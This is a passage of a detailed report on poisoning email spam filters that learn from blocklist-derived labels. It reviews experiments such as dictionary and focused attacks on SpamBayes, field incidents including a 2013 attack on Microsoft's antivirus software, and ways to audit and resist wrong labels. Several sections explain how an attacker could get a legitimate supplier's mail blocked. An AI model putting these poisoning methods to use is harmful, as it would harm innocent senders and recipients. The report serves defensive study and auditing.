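| Lan and colleagues, targeted | The target app and what detectors tend to ignore | Altered copies of the app | Have one app flagged | 5 copies among about 32,000 apps: 80–100% success at the lenient threshold |
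| Yang and colleagues, defamation | The target program and the antivirus verdicts | Altered copies of the program | Have chosen programs flagged | 100 copies per target: 87.5% success with 13 engines |

Knowledge of the filter seems to matter less than knowledge of the target. Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector's design or training data, and the attack still worked on eight detectors. The focused attack on SpamBayes, however, was more successful when the attacker could guess more of the target's words.

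The malware attackers had a copy of the program they wanted to defame, so they did not have to guess what it contained. This probably explains part of the gap between five copies and 300 messages. The type of model may also explain some of it, since SpamBayes scores each word separately, while more flexible models can learn an exception for one small group of examples.

The amount of correctly labelled data about the target also matters. Yang and colleagues chose their 60 main targets from files they had kept out of the training set, so the detectors had no correctly labelled copy of the target to counter the poisoned ones. The closest case in email is a new supplier writing to a customer for the first time.

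When a supplier is wrongly listed and its own mail becomes the poison, the focused attack results may overstate the number of messages needed, because nobody has to guess any words. The malware results may understate that number, because the poisoned copies were almost identical to the target, while two messages from the same supplier usually differ more.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole chain in email. Such a test would get a sender onto a blocklist, use the listing to label the sender's mail, retrain a filter on that mail, and measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. A mail provider may have done this privately.

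Researchers have tested parts of this attack. In the HADES study, Li, Lu and colleagues got real servers blocklisted but didn't retrain a filter. Miller and colleagues studied a filter that learns from blocklisted senders, but they generated the attack text themselves. Nelson and colleagues assumed that their attack messages would be labelled spam. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) tested mislabelling in the opposite direction, adding a trigger to 10% of the training spam and directly changing its label to ham.

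Graham-Cumming connected automatic labelling to retraining in a single run, but the labels came from the filter's own verdicts and the poison was not designed to block legitimate mail. Lan et al. and Yang et al. showed that a real labelling service would return false labels and, separately, that false labels would corrupt a detector. They assumed that a developer would collect the poisoned files between those two steps. The allergy attack on the worm detector Autograph is probably the closest to a complete chain, but it doesn't involve email.

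All these experiments count examples that have already reached the training data. Many of a listed sender's messages would never get that far, so an attacker could need to send many more than the experiments counted. If only one message in ten became a training example, the dictionary attack would require about 1,000 book-length messages instead of 101, and the focused attack would require 3,000 ordinary messages.

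The size of the victim's training set also matters, but more for some words than for others. An attacker would need about 10,000 dictionary messages to make up 1% of a training set of a million. But size makes no difference for a name that has never appeared in the recipient's legitimate mail, because its SpamBayes score then depends only on how many spam messages contain it. One bad word is rarely enough to block a message, so the attacker would have to poison several. Nobody has measured how many of the attacker's messages a blocklist-based filter would train on.

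## Has this been seen in working systems?

No public account appears to describe an attacker who used automatic labels to make a working email filter block legitimate mail. Attackers have fed false labels to email filters, but they did it to get spam delivered. Microsoft has described an attack that made its antivirus software block harmless files. Microsoft's email filters have blocked plenty of legitimate mail, but with no sign of an attacker.

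| Case | Was there an attacker? | Were false labels the route? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webmail votes, described in 2011 | Yes | Yes | Spam treated as legitimate |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes, according to Google | Yes | None reported |
| Microsoft antivirus, 2013 | Yes, according to Microsoft, but unidentified | Probably | Harmless programs flagged |
| Allegations against Kaspersky, 2015 | Disputed | Yes, if the allegations are true | Harmless files disabled or deleted |
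| Exchange Online, April 2025 | None shown | Unknown | Legitimate mail blocked |
| Exchange Online, February 2026 | None shown | No | Legitimate mail blocked |

### False votes in webmail

Webmail providers let users vote on whether a message is spam and use the votes to filter other people's mail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes how spammers exploited this in a "vote gaming attack". Bots took over large numbers of webmail accounts and used them to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam the accounts received. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate, so the servers sending it could continue for longer.

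Gmail has faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), who worked on anti-abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is a first-hand account from the operator, which can see who submits the reports. But Bursztein doesn't say how Google recognised the attempts or whether any changed what Gmail delivered.

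These spammers wanted their spam delivered, but the same accounts could also get legitimate mail blocked, for example by voting "spam" on a supplier's newsletters.

Outside email, Bursztein reports people turning feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor. In other cases, attackers gave fake likes to innocent people's content, sometimes to get Google to penalise the owners. Getting an innocent sender onto a blocklist works the same way, because the attacker creates bad behaviour that is blamed on the victim.

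### The attack on Microsoft's antivirus software

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems identified three harmless programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, a service from Epson and a small file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Jia and Batchelder in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours, then found that someone had poisoned the systems a day before the errors with hundreds of specially crafted files.

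The attacks continued, and *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of slides from that October, reported thousands of crafted files a month. It also reported suspect telemetry, the data that installed copies of the software send back. The slides describe attackers exploiting the way antivirus companies share samples. Some files imitated something that another company's product already detected. According to Batchelder, quoted on the blog cyberinfocts (2013), one company would detect such a file as a known threat and pass it on to others, which made the file look more important than it was. Attackers could also falsify the telemetry on how common a file was and how long it had existed.

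Microsoft had automated this work for much the same reasons that spam filters label mail automatically. There was too much malware for people to examine, and each sample circulated only briefly.

This is the strongest field evidence that poisoning can get harmless material blocked. Microsoft had the crafted files and was admitting that outsiders had manipulated its own product. But it did not name an attacker, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a check of its account. It is also unclear whether a learning classifier was involved. If the systems generated signatures from the files, the case is closer to allergy attacks on worm detectors than to poisoning a Bayes filter.

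### The allegations against Kaspersky

Two years later, Menn (2015) reported in the Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* that two former employees of the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab had accused it of such attacks. They said that it had tricked competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious, and that its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They alleged that staff had worked out how rival products recognised malware and then doctored copies of common files. If a doctored copy looked enough like the original, a rival product that flagged the copy would flag the original too.

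Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said it had been a victim itself. In 2012, an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and several companies' products then flagged harmless files. Reuters reported Kaspersky's claim that the manipulation had made its products misclassify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Antivirus companies met privately in October 2013 to exchange information, but in 2015 Kaspersky still did not know who was responsible.

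The accusation remains unproven. The former employees were anonymous, and *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products* pointed out that the Reuters story gave few specifics, such as which files Kaspersky had supposedly targeted.

There is better evidence that antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts, because Kaspersky tested this openly in 2010. It falsely labelled harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had also labelled them dangerous, according to a Reuters story quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Reuters described ten files made by a German computer magazine, but Kaspersky's statement mentions 20 samples that the company uploaded.

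Boris Sharov, the head of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test in which nobody supplied a false verdict. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov said many companies simply followed the leaders. If he was right, mistaken verdicts can spread between products in the same way as planted ones.

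Sharov thought that a company which analysed every file itself would never be fooled like this. Kurt Wismer, commenting under the article, answered that sharing verdicts is a sensible division of labour, and that a trusted competitor's verdicts are among the least likely to be wrong. Both points apply to blocklists. An operator that reuses another list's data covers more senders with less work, but it imports that list's mistakes, including any that an attacker caused.

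### When Exchange Online blocked legitimate mail

In April 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, had two failures that closely resembled the effects of a poisoned filter. From 22 to 24 April, a machine-learning model flagged legitimate mail from Adobe as spam, particularly messages with Adobe links, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. On 25 April, mail from Gmail accounts began going to spam. Microsoft said its model had misjudged legitimate messages because they resembled mail used in spam attacks, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*.

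Microsoft went back to an earlier model on 1 May, according to HEAL Security's *Microsoft Exchange Online Flagging Gmail Emails as Spam*. A status page copied by Hiroshima University, *M365 Service Status* (2025), listed the service as restored the next day.

This resemblance between Gmail messages and spam could have come from poisoned labels, or from correct labels if spammers had recently sent a lot of mail through Gmail accounts. Microsoft's explanation doesn't cover how the model learned the resemblance or where its training labels came from, and it contains no evidence of an attacker. The repair doesn't show which cause was responsible, because going back to an earlier model would fix the problem in either case.

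In a longer failure unrelated to training, Exchange Online quarantined some users' legitimate messages as phishing between 5 and 12 February 2026. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web addresses, intended to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Microsoft also ran into a problem with the unblocking process before it could release the quarantined messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*.

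To users, the February failure looked much like the ones in April 2025. It could also have put wrong labels into the training data of any company that trained a filter that week on mail quarantined by Exchange Online.

### Why filter developers had doubts

Much of the early scepticism was about spammers who pad their messages to get past a filter. Paul Graham, who popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that a spammer would need the words that are especially common in one person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work. These words differ for every recipient, and Graham-Cumming quotes Graham as saying that spammers have no way of finding them. This is a good argument when the spammer is writing to a million strangers, but it is much weaker when the sender is a rival bidder who can guess many of the recipient's words.

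Developers also doubted the laboratory results. In 2004, Wittel and Wu reported that 50 common English words were enough to get a spam message past SpamBayes. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the SpamBayes developers' list, Montanaro (2004) could not see why, since the filter should have ignored most of those words as neutral. Meyer (2004) replied that Wittel and Wu seemed to have trained the filter on every message, which he thought was poor practice, and to have mixed mail from different collections. The test message also had only two header lines, so the filter lacked much of the evidence it normally uses.

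SpamAssassin's developers took attacks on legitimate mail seriously. In a presentation, they (2004) described an attack that "does work", in which spammers fill spam with conversational words and get users to train the filter on it. This pushes the scores of legitimate mail towards spam. The developers cited a report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd that had tested the attack.

After Nelson and colleagues published their SpamBayes paper, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes list, that the attack was very similar to one he had reported four years earlier, and that he had not seen spammers use it since. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. He still thought RONI, a defence that drops training messages which make the filter worse, might be worth adding.

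Mason's remark is good evidence that bulk spammers were not using dictionary attacks widely then, because many users would otherwise have complained about their filters. It is weaker evidence about focused attacks, which are harder to notice and may come from someone who isn't a spammer.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, demonstrated an easy attack on POPFile, the filter Graham-Cumming had written. Five months earlier, in February 2006, he had called poisoning "either impractical or defeatable". POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a word only slightly associated with legitimate mail, repeated 1,000 times, could outweigh everything else in a spam message and get it delivered. When the user corrected the mistake, the filter added 1,000 to that word's spam count.

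They sent three such messages, repeating "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected the filter each time. POPFile then classified a friendly four-line reply containing those words as spam. The printed probabilities are identical to those for a different message earlier in the article, probably because of a copying error, so the exact figures are unreliable. The demonstration also used a weakness that is easily removed by capping how often a word counts in one message. Still, every label was correct, and the user did exactly what the filter's makers recommended.

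### Telling an attack from a mistake

When a filter blocks a supplier's invoices, the customer sees the same thing whether somebody poisoned the filter or the filter made an ordinary mistake. The invoices don't arrive. Bayes' rule shows how little this reveals:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | mistake).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one attack for every 100 ordinary mistakes. If missing invoices are equally likely in both cases, finding them leaves the odds of an attack at 1 to 100. To raise the odds, an investigator needs evidence that mistakes rarely produce. Evidence found in half of all attacks but only one in 1,000 mistakes is 500 times as likely in an attack, so it would raise the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

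Microsoft had evidence like that in 2013, because hardly anyone accidentally builds hundreds of files that imitate other companies' malware detections. There is less such evidence in email, because an ordinary business letter from a listed server may come from an innocent customer who shares the server. If the attacker gets the supplier's own server listed, as the HADES field tests suggest is possible, every message in the training data is genuine.

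Different parties also hold the records that could reveal such an attack. The blocklist operator knows which messages reached its traps, but keeps much of this secret to protect the traps. The supplier may have logs of what its server sent. The customer, or the customer's email provider, has the training data. Filter operators rarely publish that data, partly because it consists of other people's mail. A filter that stores only word counts may no longer have the messages. The blocklist entry may also have expired before anyone asks about the missing invoices.

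Security executives told Reuters that the damage from planted false positives in antivirus software was similarly hard to assess, because the products produce false positives for many other reasons and companies catch many incidents after only a few customers have noticed. Confirmed attacks could therefore be scarce because attacks are rare or because victims seldom recognise them.

Even complete records might not show intent. An ordinary message sent to a spamtrap could come from a customer who mistyped a friend's address or from an attacker with an account on the same server. The records also would not show whether a spammer who padded an advertisement with business vocabulary meant to poison the filter or only to get past it.

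## How can automatic labels be audited?

An operator can correct a wrong label without knowing whether an attacker caused it. A useful audit finds out how often the labelling rule is wrong, which senders it is wrong about, and how quickly the operator can remove bad labels. Word counts alone don't provide this information, so a filter that keeps nothing else needs better records before it can be audited.

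### Recording where each label came from

The record for each training message should contain the label, the time, the sender's IP address and domain, and every result that contributed to the label, including the exact code a blocklist returned. The time matters because blocklist listings can change quickly. In Li and colleagues' field tests, Spamcop removed and relisted the test server at intervals of five minutes to an hour, so two messages from that server on the same morning could have received different labels.

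Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, call such information provenance. They use it to divide training data into segments by origin, such as one sensor or one Twitter account, and assume that nobody can forge the provenance records. For email, the natural segment is the sending server's IP address, which the receiving server observes directly. The sender's domain is suitable only if SPF or DKIM has confirmed it, because otherwise an attacker's mail could end up in the victim's segment.

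In a filter that counts words, the operator can withdraw a label by subtraction. Suppose the filter has wrongly learned 50 messages from Hartwell, the invented supplier, as spam. The operator subtracts those messages from the spam counts of the words they contain, and 50 from the total number of spam messages. The counts are then the same as if the filter had never learned the messages. This works only if the operator has kept the messages or a list of the words in each. A neural network has no such counts, so the operator normally has to retrain it. If the filter's own verdicts have since become training labels, the operator may need to withdraw some of those labels too.

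Deciding when to withdraw a label is harder. Most blocklist entries expire within a few weeks whether they were right or wrong, so an operator who withdrew labels at every expiry would soon have little spam left to train on. An entry's removal before its usual expiry date is better evidence of a mistake, and a notice from the list operator about a faulty detection method is better still. Even then, leaving the messages out of the training data is safer than relabelling them as ham, because spammers also get themselves delisted.

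Cryptography can protect these records from tampering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a paper from Microsoft, proposes this approach for training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also mentions provenance and integrity checks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as protection for already cleaned data. Neither measure shows that a label was right in the first place, so if a blocklist wrongly lists Hartwell, a tamper-proof record will preserve the mistake.

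### How many messages to sample

The simplest way to measure a labelling rule's errors is to draw messages at random and have someone check the labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels are all right is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, the sample must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

If 1% of the labels are wrong, an auditor must check 299 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If 0.1% are wrong, the auditor must check 2,995. At ten seconds a message, the smaller sample takes about 50 minutes and the larger one more than eight hours.

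An operator who checks 299 labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are wrong. But in a training set of 10,000 messages, 1% is 100 messages, about as many as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed.

Ordinary mistakes also make poisoning harder to detect. Suppose that 1% of labels are wrong by accident and another 0.1% because of an attack. A sample of 299 will contain about three wrong labels, but has only a 26% chance of including any from the attack. The operator can roughly estimate the error rate but will probably learn nothing about the poisoning.

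### Sampling by source and by sender

Wrong listings mislabel one sender's mail at a time, so it makes sense to sample in the same way. Take a training set of 100,000 messages, of which 10,000 are labelled spam because of one blocklist. Those 10,000 came from 200 servers. One of the servers is Hartwell's, and all of its mail is legitimate. The table gives the number of messages somebody has to check for at least a 95% chance of finding the mistake:

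| How the operator samples | Hartwell sent 100 messages | Hartwell sent 5 messages |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole training set | 2,950 | about 45,000 |
| At random from the blocklist's 10,000 labels | 294 | about 4,500 |
| One message from each of the 200 servers | 200 | 200 |

Sampling by source reduces the work to about a tenth, because the blocklist supplied a tenth of the labels. Sampling by sender helps most when the victim sends little mail. A random sample of messages would rarely include a supplier that sent only five, but a sample of senders would draw from only 200 servers, including that supplier's.

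Checking one message per server is enough only if all of that server's mail has the wrong label. A shared server may send 95 spam messages for every five legitimate ones, so a single message would probably be spam. The operator can check several messages from such servers, or sample by domain as well.

An attacker with many servers can also make this method laborious. Li and colleagues cite a cost of less than one cent per IP address, and 5,000 servers sending one message each would leave the operator with 5,000 messages to check. Grouping the servers by hosting company or network may help. The method works much better for a wrongly listed supplier, whose mail comes from a few fixed addresses.

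### Testing a source by removing it

A source removal test measures how a label source affects the filter. The operator trains one filter with the source's labels and another without them, then runs both on ham, messages that somebody has confirmed as legitimate. If the filter trained without the source blocks fewer of these messages, the operator has reason to suspect the source.

Baracaldo and colleagues apply this test to each segment of the training data and permanently remove any segment the model does better without. Testing all the messages from one origin together makes the effect of poison easier to see than testing them individually, as RONI does. It also needs less retraining. If 200 servers sent 10,000 messages between them, the operator trains only about 200 alternative filters.

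Baracaldo and colleagues report that their method outperformed a calibrated version of RONI. However, in their tests, each simulated device sent either only poisoned data or only good data. A shared mail server sends both, so removing all of its mail would also discard correct labels.

They also measured overall accuracy, which is a poor way to detect a focused attack. Suppose the trusted set contains 2,000 legitimate messages, four of them from Hartwell. The filter blocks ten of the 2,000 when it trains with a certain blocklist and six when it trains without it. The false positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance. But both filters classified the same messages, so the operator can look at the four whose classification changed. If they are Hartwell's four invoices, the cause is fairly clear. If the trusted set had contained no mail from Hartwell or a similar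 firm, the test would have missed the problem.

Removing a source also leaves the filter with fewer spam examples, which can lower false positives even if every label was correct. The operator can check for this by training a third filter with the same number of spam labels removed at random. The operator should also test each filter on a trusted set of spam to measure how much more spam gets through without the source.

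### Testing without trusted mail

When nobody has checked any of the mail, the operator can train the filter on half of the collected data and test it on the other half. But a bad source's labels will be in both halves, so the test will count the source's mistakes as correct when the filter has learned to repeat them.

In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues added 30 poisoned points to 200 good ones. Removing the poisoned points from the training half moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the test half still contained poisoned labels and the corrected model's predictions didn't match them. When they removed the suspect source from both halves, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. An operator can remove a suspect source only with a record of which source supplied each point.

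Removing one source at a time can miss errors when sources overlap. If two blocklists both contain Hartwell's server, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still labels the invoices as spam. Each source passes the test although both are wrong. *WeShap* (2024) evaluates labelling rules with Shapley values, which can account for this overlap. A source's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the sources could be added. If either list alone causes ten false positives and both together still cause ten, each gets a value of five. The full calculation can take a lot of computation, since ten sources can mean training 1,024 filters.

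### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Auditors can estimate the accuracy of several label sources from how often the sources agree, without knowing any true labels. The method comes from weak supervision, which means learning from several imperfect labelling rules instead of hand-made labels. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, mention Gmail among its users, though not specifically for spam filtering.

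Let Y be a message's true class, with +1 for spam and −1 for ham, and let v<sub>i</sub> be the label from source i. The accuracy of source i is a<sub>i</sub> = E[v<sub>i</sub>Y], the share of labels it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A source that is right 95% of the time has a<sub>i</sub> = 0.9. If spam and ham are equally common and the source errs equally often on both, a<sub>i</sub> is also the correlation between its labels and the true classes.

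Nobody can observe a<sub>i</sub> directly, because Y is unknown. But Y² is always 1, so if two sources make independent errors given the truth, then

E[v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>] = E[v<sub>i</sub>Y] · E[v<sub>j</sub>Y] = a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>.

The left side is the share of messages on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree, which anyone can count. Three sources give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose the pairwise agreements are 0.72 for sources 1 and 2, 0.63 for sources 1 and 3, and 0.56 for sources 2 and 3. Then

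a<sub>1</sub> = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9,

and the same calculation gives 0.8 for source 2 and 0.7 for source 3. The sources are therefore right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time. Three sources that were wrong that often would agree just as much, so the method also has to assume that they generally do better than chance.

*SALUS* (2026) uses this approach to audit the answers in benchmarks that test whether a program can turn a question into a database query. It combines evidence from the query's results, its structure and its match with the question. The equivalent for email would combine sender lists, tests on the message body and user reports.

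Blocklists fit the method less well, even when they are independent. The formula works for independent sources that err equally often on spam and ham, but blocklists miss a lot of spam and should list very few legitimate senders. For example, three independent lists might each cover 60% of spam and no ham. If half of all mail is spam and an unlisted sender counts as a "ham" label, each list is right 80% of the time, but the formula gives 86%.

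### When two sources copy the same list

The method fails badly if two sources take their data from the same upstream list. They then agree on every message, so their pairwise agreement is 1. Each also has the same agreement c with any third source. The estimate for either copy is

√(1 × c / c) = 1.

The formula therefore rates both copies as perfect, however bad the upstream list is, and underrates the independent source. If the upstream list is right 80% of the time and the independent source 85%, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for each copy and 71% for the independent source. If an attacker gets Hartwell onto the upstream list, both copies will repeat the mistake and the formula will still rate them as perfect.

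Fu and colleagues' method lets the operator specify which sources make related errors, and it uses only sets of three sources that are independent given the true label. If two of three sources are copies, no such set exists, and the operator needs at least one more independent source. The operator also has to know which sources are copies. Li and colleagues found that Uceprotect, Spfbl and Blocklist name their collaborators on their websites, but other lists may share data without disclosing it. If two lists keep adding the same unusual entries at nearly the same time, they probably have a common source.

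A small set of hand-checked messages gives a better estimate of each source's accuracy. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses such a set to weight its labelling rules, then combines the rules as if they were independent. This would solve only part of the problem if one list were a copy of another. One source that is right 80% of the time on both classes gives odds of 4 to 1 that a message is spam. Counting the copy as independent evidence raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the copy adds no information.

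*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) proposes a method that handles copied sources better. The user states the highest error rate each source could have, and the method trains a classifier to do well under the worst set of labels consistent with those limits. An exact copy of a source adds no new limit, so it has no extra influence. To test this, Arachie and Huang combined one good source with more and more copies of a bad one. Ordinary averaging became steadily less accurate and another common method became no more accurate than guessing, while their method stayed fairly stable.

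The more stable method can be less accurate. On the same medical data, with three different sources, averaging was right 94.2% of the time and their method 80.3%. On a collection of phishing websites their method did better, with 89.5% against 84.6%, but its advantage shrank to less than one percentage point when they guessed the error limits instead of measuring them. An overall error limit also can't rule out a small cluster of mistakes. For example, a blocklist could be wrong about every message from Hartwell and still be well within a limit of 5%.

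### Comparing labels with similar messages

An operator can also look for labels that don't match those of similar messages. The results depend heavily on how similarity is measured, as Dey and Islam (2026) found for images in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They studied an attack that changes 3% of the training labels so that a model misclassifies any image containing a hidden pattern. They looked for the changed labels by comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours.

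The measure of success was the chance that a wrong label looks more suspicious than a right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For dogs relabelled as cats, the result was only 54.6% when the similarities came from a model trained on the poisoned labels, but 96.7% when they came from a public model that had never been trained on them. The poisoned model had already learned to group the mislabelled images together. For the same reason, a poisoned spam filter is likely to be bad at detecting wrong labels in its own training data, and a general language model may be better.

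Dey and Islam also warn against choosing an audit by how many wrong labels it finds. One method ranked wrong labels better than theirs on two of four tasks, but retraining on the labels it kept left the attack 2.6 times as successful as theirs did on one of those two. The final test of an audit should therefore be how the retrained filter performs, including on mail from likely victims. Even their preferred audit left about a quarter of the attack's effect on three of the four tasks, and an attacker who knew how it worked could get around it.

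For email, the comparison should leave out other messages from the same sender. Hartwell's invoices mostly resemble each other, and after a wrong listing they may all have the same wrong label. The operator can see that the labels disagree only by comparing these invoices with other companies' invoices.

### Rules that prevent bad labels

An operator can also change the labelling rule so that fewer wrong labels get into the training data. NIST notes that if an attacker controls the labelling function, inserting several mislabelled samples can be enough for a targeted attack. A predictable rule based on a blocklist gives an attacker much of that control. A filter can still use the blocklist to block or score mail while setting stricter conditions for training, so the main drawback is that it learns about new spam later or not at all.

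**A filter can require independent evidence from sender and content before it learns a message as spam.** SpamAssassin partly does this by requiring a minimum number of points from both the header and the body. But the two aren't independent if the body points come from looking up a link on the same operator's domain blocklist, because one mistake can then satisfy both minimums. The drawback of this requirement is that the filter won't learn from spam with nothing suspicious in its text, which language models have made easier to write. Checks on claimed identity could replace some of the lost evidence. Liu and colleagues' detector caught 86.4% of phishing messages written by a language model, and in tests on older phishing collections it wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate mail. It would normally pass a genuine invoice sent from Hartwell's own domain, even during a false listing. But it looks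 for impersonation, so it doesn't help with ordinary advertising.

Delaying training by a week gives a wrongly listed sender time to complain, since RFC 6471 requires list operators to answer most removal requests within seven days. The filter should record the listing when the message arrives and then watch for early removal. If it looks up the sender only at the end of the week, a supplier wrongly listed on the sixth day will have its earlier mail mislabelled too. The delay also keeps the filter a week behind. If spammers change their wording every three days, it will learn each version after they have stopped using it. The blocklist will still stop mail from listed servers, but the same text from an unlisted server is more likely to get through.

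**Capping each sender's share** stops one server from filling the training data, but the cap has to be very low to protect a rare name. In the earlier example, about five mislabelled messages were enough to make "Hartwell" neutral, and twenty would raise its spam score to about 0.79. A cap of five messages per server would give good protection if the supplier has only one or two servers. An attacker who rents many cheap servers can avoid the cap unless it also applies to whole networks. The cap also makes the training data less varied, because the filter will ignore most of what the busiest spam servers send. Removing near-duplicates before applying the cap reduces this loss.

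**An operator can refuse to train on blocklist evidence alone.** This rule is weaker than requiring suspicious content, because any independent evidence is enough, such as reports from several users. It would keep a falsely listed supplier's ordinary mail out of the spam class, unless something else about the mail also counted against it. However, an attacker who writes the messages can satisfy the rule by adding something suspicious. The rule also leaves out spam that only the blocklist recognised, which may contain the new wording the filter most needs to learn. An operator can measure this loss by training one filter with those labels and one without, then comparing how much recent, hand-checked spam each misses.

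## Can the learning method tolerate wrong labels?

Some learning methods tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are spread over all kinds of mail. They do much worse when the errors are concentrated in one sender's mail, because the filter has little correct evidence about that sender. Most of these methods also need some mail with labels the operator can trust, and that mail may include nothing from the targeted sender.

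### Testing each message before learning it

Nelson and colleagues proposed RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) alongside their attacks on SpamBayes. It tests each new message as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training data, and another 50 for checking.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 messages each filter gets wrong.
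4. Do this with five different samples and average the results. If the new message does too much harm, leave it out of training.

The training samples are tiny, which makes the effect of one message visible. Among 10,000 messages, it would usually be too small to measure.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off could separate the two. About 25 of the 50 checking messages were ham, so even ordinary spam could noticeably damage such a small filter.

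RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet, and the checking sample may contain nothing like it. Suppose Hartwell, the invented supplier, wrote 0.1% of the legitimate mail. Five checking samples with 25 ham messages each would have only a 12% chance of including anything from Hartwell. If they did include one invoice and the filter misclassified it, the average loss would be 0.2 messages, far below the cut-off.

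The method also assumes that the existing training data are clean. If 1% of them were already poisoned, nearly one in five of the 20-message samples would contain an attack message. In those cases the first filter would already be damaged, so adding another attack message would seem to do less harm. Miller and colleagues similarly object that if the poison is already in the original training set, the operator would have to try an enormous number of subsets to find it.

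Computation is a smaller problem for a word-counting filter. Testing 10,000 messages means training up to 100,000 filters, but each one learns from about 20 messages. Training that many neural networks could take a great deal of computation.

### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If it raised them all by a similar amount, spam would still score higher than ham, and the operator could repair the filter by moving its thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tested this idea as a second defence.

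Their method trains a filter on half of the training data and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, it counts the spam that scores below t and the ham that scores above t. These are the mistakes a filter would make if it used t as its only threshold. The method then calculates the share of those mistakes that are spam:

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t).

This share is close to 0 when t is very low and close to 1 when t is very high. The method puts the upper limit for "ham" where g(t) is 0.05 and the lower limit for "spam" where it is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower "unsure" range.

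With a training set of 10,000 messages, this defence kept all ham out of the spam class at every size of dictionary attack tested. A moderate amount of ham became "unsure", but so did almost all spam, even when the attack made up only 1% of the training data. A filter that is unsure about nearly all spam saves its user little work. The result also suggests that the attack had mixed up the order of the scores, which no choice of thresholds can fix.

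The published test covers only dictionary attacks, but the method looks unsuitable for focused attacks. In the earlier worked example, 300 poisoned messages raised the score of a legitimate message to 0.97. To let that message through, the operator would have to raise the spam threshold above 0.97 for everyone's mail.

### Relabelling messages that disagree with their neighbours

Another approach is to keep suspicious messages and correct their labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) compares each training example with the k examples most similar to it. If a large enough share of these neighbours have the same label, the method gives the example that label too. The operator chooses k and the share required, which must be at least half.

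The method assumes that harmful wrong labels are isolated. They tend to be on examples that clearly belong to one class, so most neighbours will have the right label and outvote the wrong one.

One of the tests used Spambase, an old benchmark that reduces each email to a list of numbers such as word frequencies. Paudice and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 emails. The attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and changed the labels that would do the most harm. Changing 20% of the labels raised the error rate to 4.5 times its original level, and relabelling brought it back to about that level. Without an attack, the defence slightly increased errors, probably because it also changed some correct labels.

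Relabelling needed another 100 emails with trusted labels to choose k, as many as were in the training set. An operator with a large training set could use a much smaller proportion. Larger values of k worked better against heavy poisoning but slightly worse against light poisoning, and the operator doesn't know in advance which to expect.

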